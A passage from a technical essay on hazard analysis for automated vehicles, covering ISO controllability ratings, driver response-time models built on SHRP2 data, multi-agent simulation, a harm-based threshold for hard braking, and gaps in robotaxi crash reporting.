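The team justified the first two ratings by describing a driver 35 m behind who responds after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². They added that tailgating and speeding are common on German motorways. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s², the driver they described never gets closer than about 21 m. The next table shows the results of full braking, taken here as 7 m/s², at other following gaps. A common German rule of thumb is to keep a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h.

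| Gap kept by the driver behind | Braking from 90 km/h | Braking from 12 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Half the speedometer reading (45 m or 6 m) | Stops, almost touching | Stops with 0.9 m to spare |
| 1.4 seconds, as in the team's example (35 m or 4.7 m) | Hits at 39 km/h | Hits at 9 km/h |
| 0.8 seconds (20 m or 2.7 m) | Hits at 42 km/h | Hits at 12 km/h |

At 12 km/h, it hardly matters which following driver analysts assume, because even a tailgater in a car would probably cause no more than a dent. At 90 km/h, that assumption determines whether they predict a fright or a serious crash. If they think 92% of following drivers would cope, the controllability rating is C2 and the level is B, but at 88% the rating is C3 and the level is C. Few experts could tell 88% from 92% by judgement, yet Stolte and colleagues state that their severity and controllability ratings were based purely on the experts'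 contributions.

The team's rating for a stop in a lane where traffic joins the motorway depends even more on this assumption. They gave it S2 and E4, but C0 for controllability, so it needed no safety integrity level. If they had assumed that some drivers would pull out round the vehicle without looking properly, as the SUV's driver did on US 101, they could easily have defended C2, which would have raised the result to level B.

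Designers can also change the rating by giving other people more time to react. In Stolte's analysis, a fault that steers the vehicle sharply into the next lane is hard for anyone to control, and gets level D. The team limited how far the automation could turn the wheels. With this limit, a lane-following fault makes the vehicle drift sideways at only around 0.4 m/s, and other drivers can usually brake or steer away, so the fault needs only level B. The level D requirement moves to the steering limit, which is much easier to get right than finding the edge of the road.

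### What ISO 21448 adds

Analysts can also use ISO 21448 to assess a car that works as designed but stops in a bad place. In the standard's account, harm starts with a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. A triggering condition, something particular about the scene, turns that insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if someone is exposed to the behaviour and nobody controls the situation.

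In the Las Vegas Zoox crash, the insufficiency was software that overreacted to cyclists beside the car, and the triggering condition was the presence of one. A fleet could drive for months without meeting that condition. Developers therefore have to evaluate known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones, for example through long-term driving and simulation.

Developers also need an acceptance criterion, a statement of how much risk is tolerable. ISO's example is a rate of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Suppose a developer decides that its car may brake hard for no reason, with a vehicle close behind, at most once in 100,000 km. To show this with 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about 300,000 km in representative traffic without doing so, which is feasible for a fleet. Showing that a car meets a criterion of one injury in 100 million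 km would take about 300 million km without an injury, so developers have good reason to set criteria for the behaviour as well as the harm.

The standard also suggests comparing the behaviour with something drivers already handle. An unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system, for instance, could be no stronger than a gust of side wind. This works well for the person at the wheel, but for a secondary hazard the comparison has to be with something the reacting party already handles. Drivers behind may cope with firm braking at a red light but not at a green one.

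### Response time and surprise

Many estimates of controllability depend on a response time. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, argue against using a fixed one. They cite Green's influential values from 2000: about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one such as ordinary brake lights, and 1.5 for a surprise. But in experiments where a lead vehicle braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Drivers who were closer when the braking started responded sooner, and the time gap at that moment explained 88% of the variation in average response times.

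A fixed response time also needs a starting point. If two cars approach a red light, the second driver expects the first to brake, so the moment the first car's brake lights come on is a poor starting point. Similarly, when a car approaches a junction on a side road, a driver on the main road may see it for several seconds before having any reason to react.

Engström and colleagues deal with both problems by starting from what the driver believes.

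1. Before the event, the driver has a prior belief, such as "the car ahead will keep going".
2. Evidence arrives that contradicts it. The brake lights come on for no visible reason, and the image of the car ahead starts to grow.
3. As the evidence builds up, the driver's belief changes to "the car ahead is braking and I have to act".
4. When the new belief is strong enough, the driver brakes or swerves.

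Response time is measured from the moment the evidence first contradicts the driver's prior belief, because until then the driver has nothing to respond to. In the junction example, that moment comes when the other car is too close to stop comfortably and is evidently not going to yield.

The speed of the response depends on how quickly the surprising evidence builds up. The researchers measured this with a "ramp-up time". For a lead vehicle that brakes, it runs from the first surprising brake light or slowing until the image of that vehicle is growing at 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second. They then fitted a straight line:

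response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the evidence is clear at once, the predicted response takes 0.63 seconds. With a ramp-up time of two seconds, it takes 1.57 seconds. These times include moving the foot to the brake pedal and end when the car starts to slow.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, one second apart. The car ahead is 1.8 m wide, and the driver behind sits 2 m back from the front bumper. If the leader brakes at 7 m/s², the formula gives a ramp-up of about 0.84 seconds and a response time of about 1.0 seconds, which is right at the limit for avoiding a collision. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s², the response takes about 1.4 seconds, but the driver has ample time. The earlier stopping distances used a fixed 1.5 seconds, so an attentive driver close behind may do better than they suggest, although brakes take a moment to reach full force.

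### How good the model is

The formula is based on 36 events from SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on their everyday drives for up to a year. Two people marked the key moments by hand, using video and measurements of the image's growth. Ramp-up time and response time had a correlation of 0.55, so the line accounts for about 30% of the variation between drivers. The rest includes differences in attention, age and visibility, as well as errors in marking the videos.

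The team also compared the formula with average response times from four driving-simulator experiments, and it explained 62% of the variation between them. It predicted 0.94 seconds for the quickest average, which was 1.04 seconds, and 2.36 seconds for the slowest, which was 3.16 seconds. The slowest responses came from an experiment at 90 km/h, a speed at which a car travels 20 m in the 0.8 seconds between the predicted and actual averages. Four averages are too few to show much, and in three of the experiments the evidence built up more slowly than in any of the 36 road events. Even so, the formula fits the four averages better than any single response time could.

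All the researchers worked for Waymo, which uses such models to judge whether its own cars respond as well as people do. An operator benefits if the human benchmark is based on slow reactions, but the team made the benchmark harder to beat by leaving out drivers who were visibly drowsy or looking away from the road. They also published the formula and its limitations, and independent researchers could repeat the fit because SHRP2 is available to them.

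The team dropped 20 of the 60 events they examined: five because the driver never responded, 14 because the driver looked away, and one because of drowsiness. This makes the benchmark demanding, but it also makes the formula too optimistic about the driver behind a robotaxi, because the excluded drivers are the sort who would run into a car that stopped without warning. A hazard analyst needs the benchmark less than the later version that Engström and colleagues suggest, which could give a range of response times with probabilities, including the rare late ones, and so help to estimate crash risk.

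Later work supports the basic criticism of fixed response times. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reports that a reference model with a fixed response time began braking later than human drivers in real near-misses. If a company compared its automated car with that model, the car could look as good as a human driver even if it responded more slowly.

The formula covers only rear-end conflicts, and people behave differently in other kinds of conflict. According to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), drivers who face an oncoming vehicle in their lane first wait, and how long they wait depends on the time left, their uncertainty and the room available. Waiting makes sense because the other driver may well return to their own lane. This matters if someone crosses the centre line to get round a stopped robotaxi, because an oncoming driver may spend the first second or two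 waiting instead of braking or steering away.

How drivers respond also matters, as well as when. The SUV's driver on US 101 responded to the stopped car by steering into a pickup. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Looking for an out* that experiments have mostly studied when drivers respond, and they used a simulator to study which manoeuvre drivers choose and how they carry it out. For a secondary hazard, the choice of manoeuvre can matter more than the delay, because braking in lane and swerving endanger different people.

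### Measuring surprise by computer

Marking videos by hand is slow, so Engström and colleagues also sketched an automatic version. A prediction program called MultiPath, trained on large amounts of driving data, estimates where another car is likely to be in one second. One second later, the computer calculates the surprise as −log(p), where p is the probability MultiPath had assigned to what happened. With natural logarithms, an outcome assigned a 90% probability scores 0.1, and one assigned 1% scores 4.6. A running total rises with each surprising observation and decays over time, and the simulated driver acts when the total reaches a threshold.

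A driver with a low threshold responds quickly but may overreact to harmless events, while a driver with a high threshold may respond too late. The researchers demonstrated this version on a single simulated cut-in, which shows how the method would work but is not yet evidence that it predicts how real drivers respond.

Developers could also measure how surprising an automated vehicle's own behaviour would be to other road users. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes using surprise to measure how predictable a road user is, both while engineers develop an automated vehicle and on board while it drives. Before braking hard at a green light, a car could calculate how unlikely that would seem to the driver behind. It might still have to brake, but the result could lead it to start earlier and brake more gently.

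### Simulating everyone at once

A response model describes one person, but many chains of events involve several. Analysts can study these with a multi-agent simulation, in which each vehicle or person is a separate program that follows its own rules and reacts to the others. They run the simulation many times under different conditions and look for accidents.

Rob Alexander and Tim Kelly, of the University of York, applied this approach to groups of machines that work together. They started from the problem that nobody knows in advance which of the many measurable features of such a group matter for safety. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (2006), Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly used machine learning to search simulation models for possible causes of accidents, and illustrated the method with a military example. Alexander developed the approach further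 in a 2007 thesis and a 2013 paper with Kelly.

A computer helps mainly because accidents often happen only when several things go wrong together. If a team lists 20 ways vehicles or people might depart from normal behaviour, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. That is too many to work through on a worksheet, but a computer can simulate each combination hundreds of times overnight.

For the stop on US 101, analysts could vary where the car halts, how busy the next lane is, whether it is raining or the hazard lights are on, and how carefully approaching drivers look. The learning program might then produce the rule that crashes cluster when the car stops within 50 m of the stop sign and the next lane is busy. Such a rule could be wrong. For example, if the wet runs also happened to have heavier traffic, the program might wrongly link the crashes to rain. Analysts can check by repeating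 the runs and changing only the rain, which they can't do with a real crash.

The number of simulated crashes depends on how the analysts assume people will behave. Suppose 10,000 drivers come off the ramp and steer round the stopped car, and another vehicle is alongside 20% of the time. If 1% of the drivers fail to check the lane and nobody else takes avoiding action, there are about 20 crashes. If 5% fail to check, there are about 100. The analysts can't use the simulation to find the right percentage, because it is one of the inputs.

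Comparisons between designs are less sensitive to wrong assumptions. Suppose staying at the stop sign leads to fewer crashes than stopping 30 m further on, whether 1% or 5% of drivers are careless. The analysts can then recommend staying at the sign without knowing the true percentage. If the ranking changes with the percentage, they should distrust it.

More realistic simulated drivers would reduce the guesswork. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a driver model that predicts how a situation may develop, builds up surprise when events contradict its beliefs, and then selects an action, so it determines both the timing and the choice of manoeuvre. The model is based on a theory of how people act rather than simply trained to copy recorded drivers. It adds no random noise as surprise builds up, so analysts who want to simulate the occasional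 very late response have to add variation another way.

Training a driver model on recordings, as MultiPath does, avoids having to write the rules by hand. But recordings consist almost entirely of ordinary driving. A model trained on millions of routine merges and hardly any stationary robotaxis will probably simulate a routine merge even when the driver is merging around a stationary robotaxi. It could reproduce everyday traffic very well and still fail to simulate a driver who looks once, turns back and steers without looking again. Before relying on a learned model to find secondary hazards, a team should test it on crashes and near-misses that were not in its training data.

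### When hard braking is worth the risk

These estimates come together when a designer has to decide how sure a car should be before it brakes hard. Let p be the chance that the threat ahead is real, and D the harm that braking would avoid if it is. Let q be the chance that someone hits the car from behind because it brakes, and S the harm of that strike, measured on the same scale as D (this S is an amount of harm, unlike the ISO severity rating). On average, hard braking does more good than harm when

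p × D > q × S

Suppose the threat is a pedestrian and D is 100. Another car is following at a reasonable distance, so q is 0.1 and S is 5. Then q × S is 0.5, and the autonomous car should brake hard if p is above 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005.

At a threshold that low, the car would brake for threats that are real only once in 200 times. In 200 such stops, it would avoid 100 units of harm once and be struck 20 times, at 5 units each, so the harm caused would equal the harm avoided. The other 199 stops would look like phantom braking to everyone who saw them. Protecting the pedestrian therefore requires some unneeded braking, and a developer that eliminated it completely would probably have made the car too slow to brake for real people.

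Now suppose a motorcyclist is close behind. A strike is more likely and far more harmful, so q is 0.6, S is 40, and q × S is 24. This raises the threshold to 0.24. A 10% chance of a pedestrian ahead would justify braking hard with the car behind, but not with the motorcyclist behind. A system that ignores what is behind it has to use the same threshold in both cases, so it will be badly wrong in at least one.

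The response model can help estimate q. In the example at 15 m/s, if 30% of drivers take longer than the one second available, q is about 0.3.

The rule leaves out a good deal.

- It assumes that braking avoids all of D. If braking avoids only half, the thresholds double to 0.01 and 0.48.
- It treats q as the same whether or not the threat is real. A driver behind who can also see the pedestrian will be ready to brake, so q is probably higher when there is nothing there.
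- It gives equal weight to everyone's injuries, although the pedestrian gains from the braking and the motorcyclist bears its risk.
- It takes p at face value. If the software reports 0.3 when the true chance is 0.1, braking in front of the motorcyclist avoids 10 units of harm on average and causes 24.
- It assumes that the threat is ahead. In the San Francisco Zoox crash it was behind, so no value of p would have justified braking hard.

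It also offers only two choices, braking hard or not at all. Suppose that moderate braking would avoid 60 of the 100 units, and that in front of the motorcyclist it would reduce q to 0.05 and S to 10. The threshold of 0.24 then no longer determines what the car should do, because moderate braking is better than none once p exceeds about 0.008, and hard braking is better than moderate only above about 0.59. Between those values, the car should brake moderately while its sensors gather more evidence.

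All of the harm figures are invented, and choosing real ones involves ethics as well as engineering. But any confidence threshold for braking implies a set of harm figures, whether or not the car's developers wrote them down. Writing them down lets a regulator ask why the developers accepted a given risk to the person behind.

### Checking the estimates on the road

Developers can check their estimates against what happens once the cars are in service. ISO 21448 lists field monitoring of incidents among its measures for the operation phase. However, the available reports cover crashes involving the automated vehicle much better than nearby crashes that don't involve it.

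| What happens | Where it gets counted |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the automated one | The company's crash report if the crash meets the reporting threshold, and often police records |
| Two other vehicles collide while avoiding it | The company's report, if the company learns that its car contributed or allegedly did; police records may not mention the car |
| A driver swerves and hits nothing | No compulsory crash report |
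| Vehicles collide in the queue after it has driven off | Police records, as an ordinary crash |

NHTSA's order covers crashes in which the automated vehicle is untouched, which is why the pickup's fall from US 101 is on record. But a company can only report a crash it knows about. Waymo's car was still standing there when the pickup fell. If the same collision had happened round a bend behind the car, Waymo might never have heard of it. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes of this kind even when they are reported.

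Reports also give a distorted picture of severity. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an automated vehicle with nobody inside. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes with an empty vehicle, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of the human crashes used for comparison. Jang notes that occupied robotaxis may travel on different roads at different times, so passengers may not account for the whole difference. Still, an analyst who takes S from past robotaxi crashes will probably set it too low for a fleet that carries more people.

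Tow counts are a poor substitute for injury counts because companies recover any automated vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In Jang's full set of reports, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159.

Companies also leave useful facts out of their written accounts. They named a police agency on the form for 512 crashes. In 237 of these, the account never mentioned the police, and the language model Jang used to read the accounts classified the crash as too minor to report to the police. If companies omit something as obvious as a police visit, analysts can't rely on their accounts to mention that a driver two cars back had to swerve.

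The largest gap is the lack of data on near-misses. In the SHRP2 data used by Engström's team, volunteers hit the vehicle ahead 119 times and nearly did so 3,669 times, or about 31 near-crashes for every crash. That ratio may not hold behind a robotaxi, but it shows how much evidence counting only crashes leaves out. If a software update cut a fleet's rear-end crashes from four a year to two, the fall could easily be luck, but at the same ratio near-crashes would fall from 124 to 62, which is unlikely to be luck.

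Automated vehicles already carry rear-facing sensors, so a company could record how hard the vehicle behind brakes each time one of its cars stops hard, and how many drivers swerve past each time one is stopped in a lane. To find crashes beyond the sensors' range, a regulator could match the time and place of police-reported crashes with the fleet's records of where its cars had stopped. Some matches would be coincidences, so the regulator would have to compare the number of matches with the number of crashes on the same stretch of road, at the same hour, on days when no robotaxi had stopped there.
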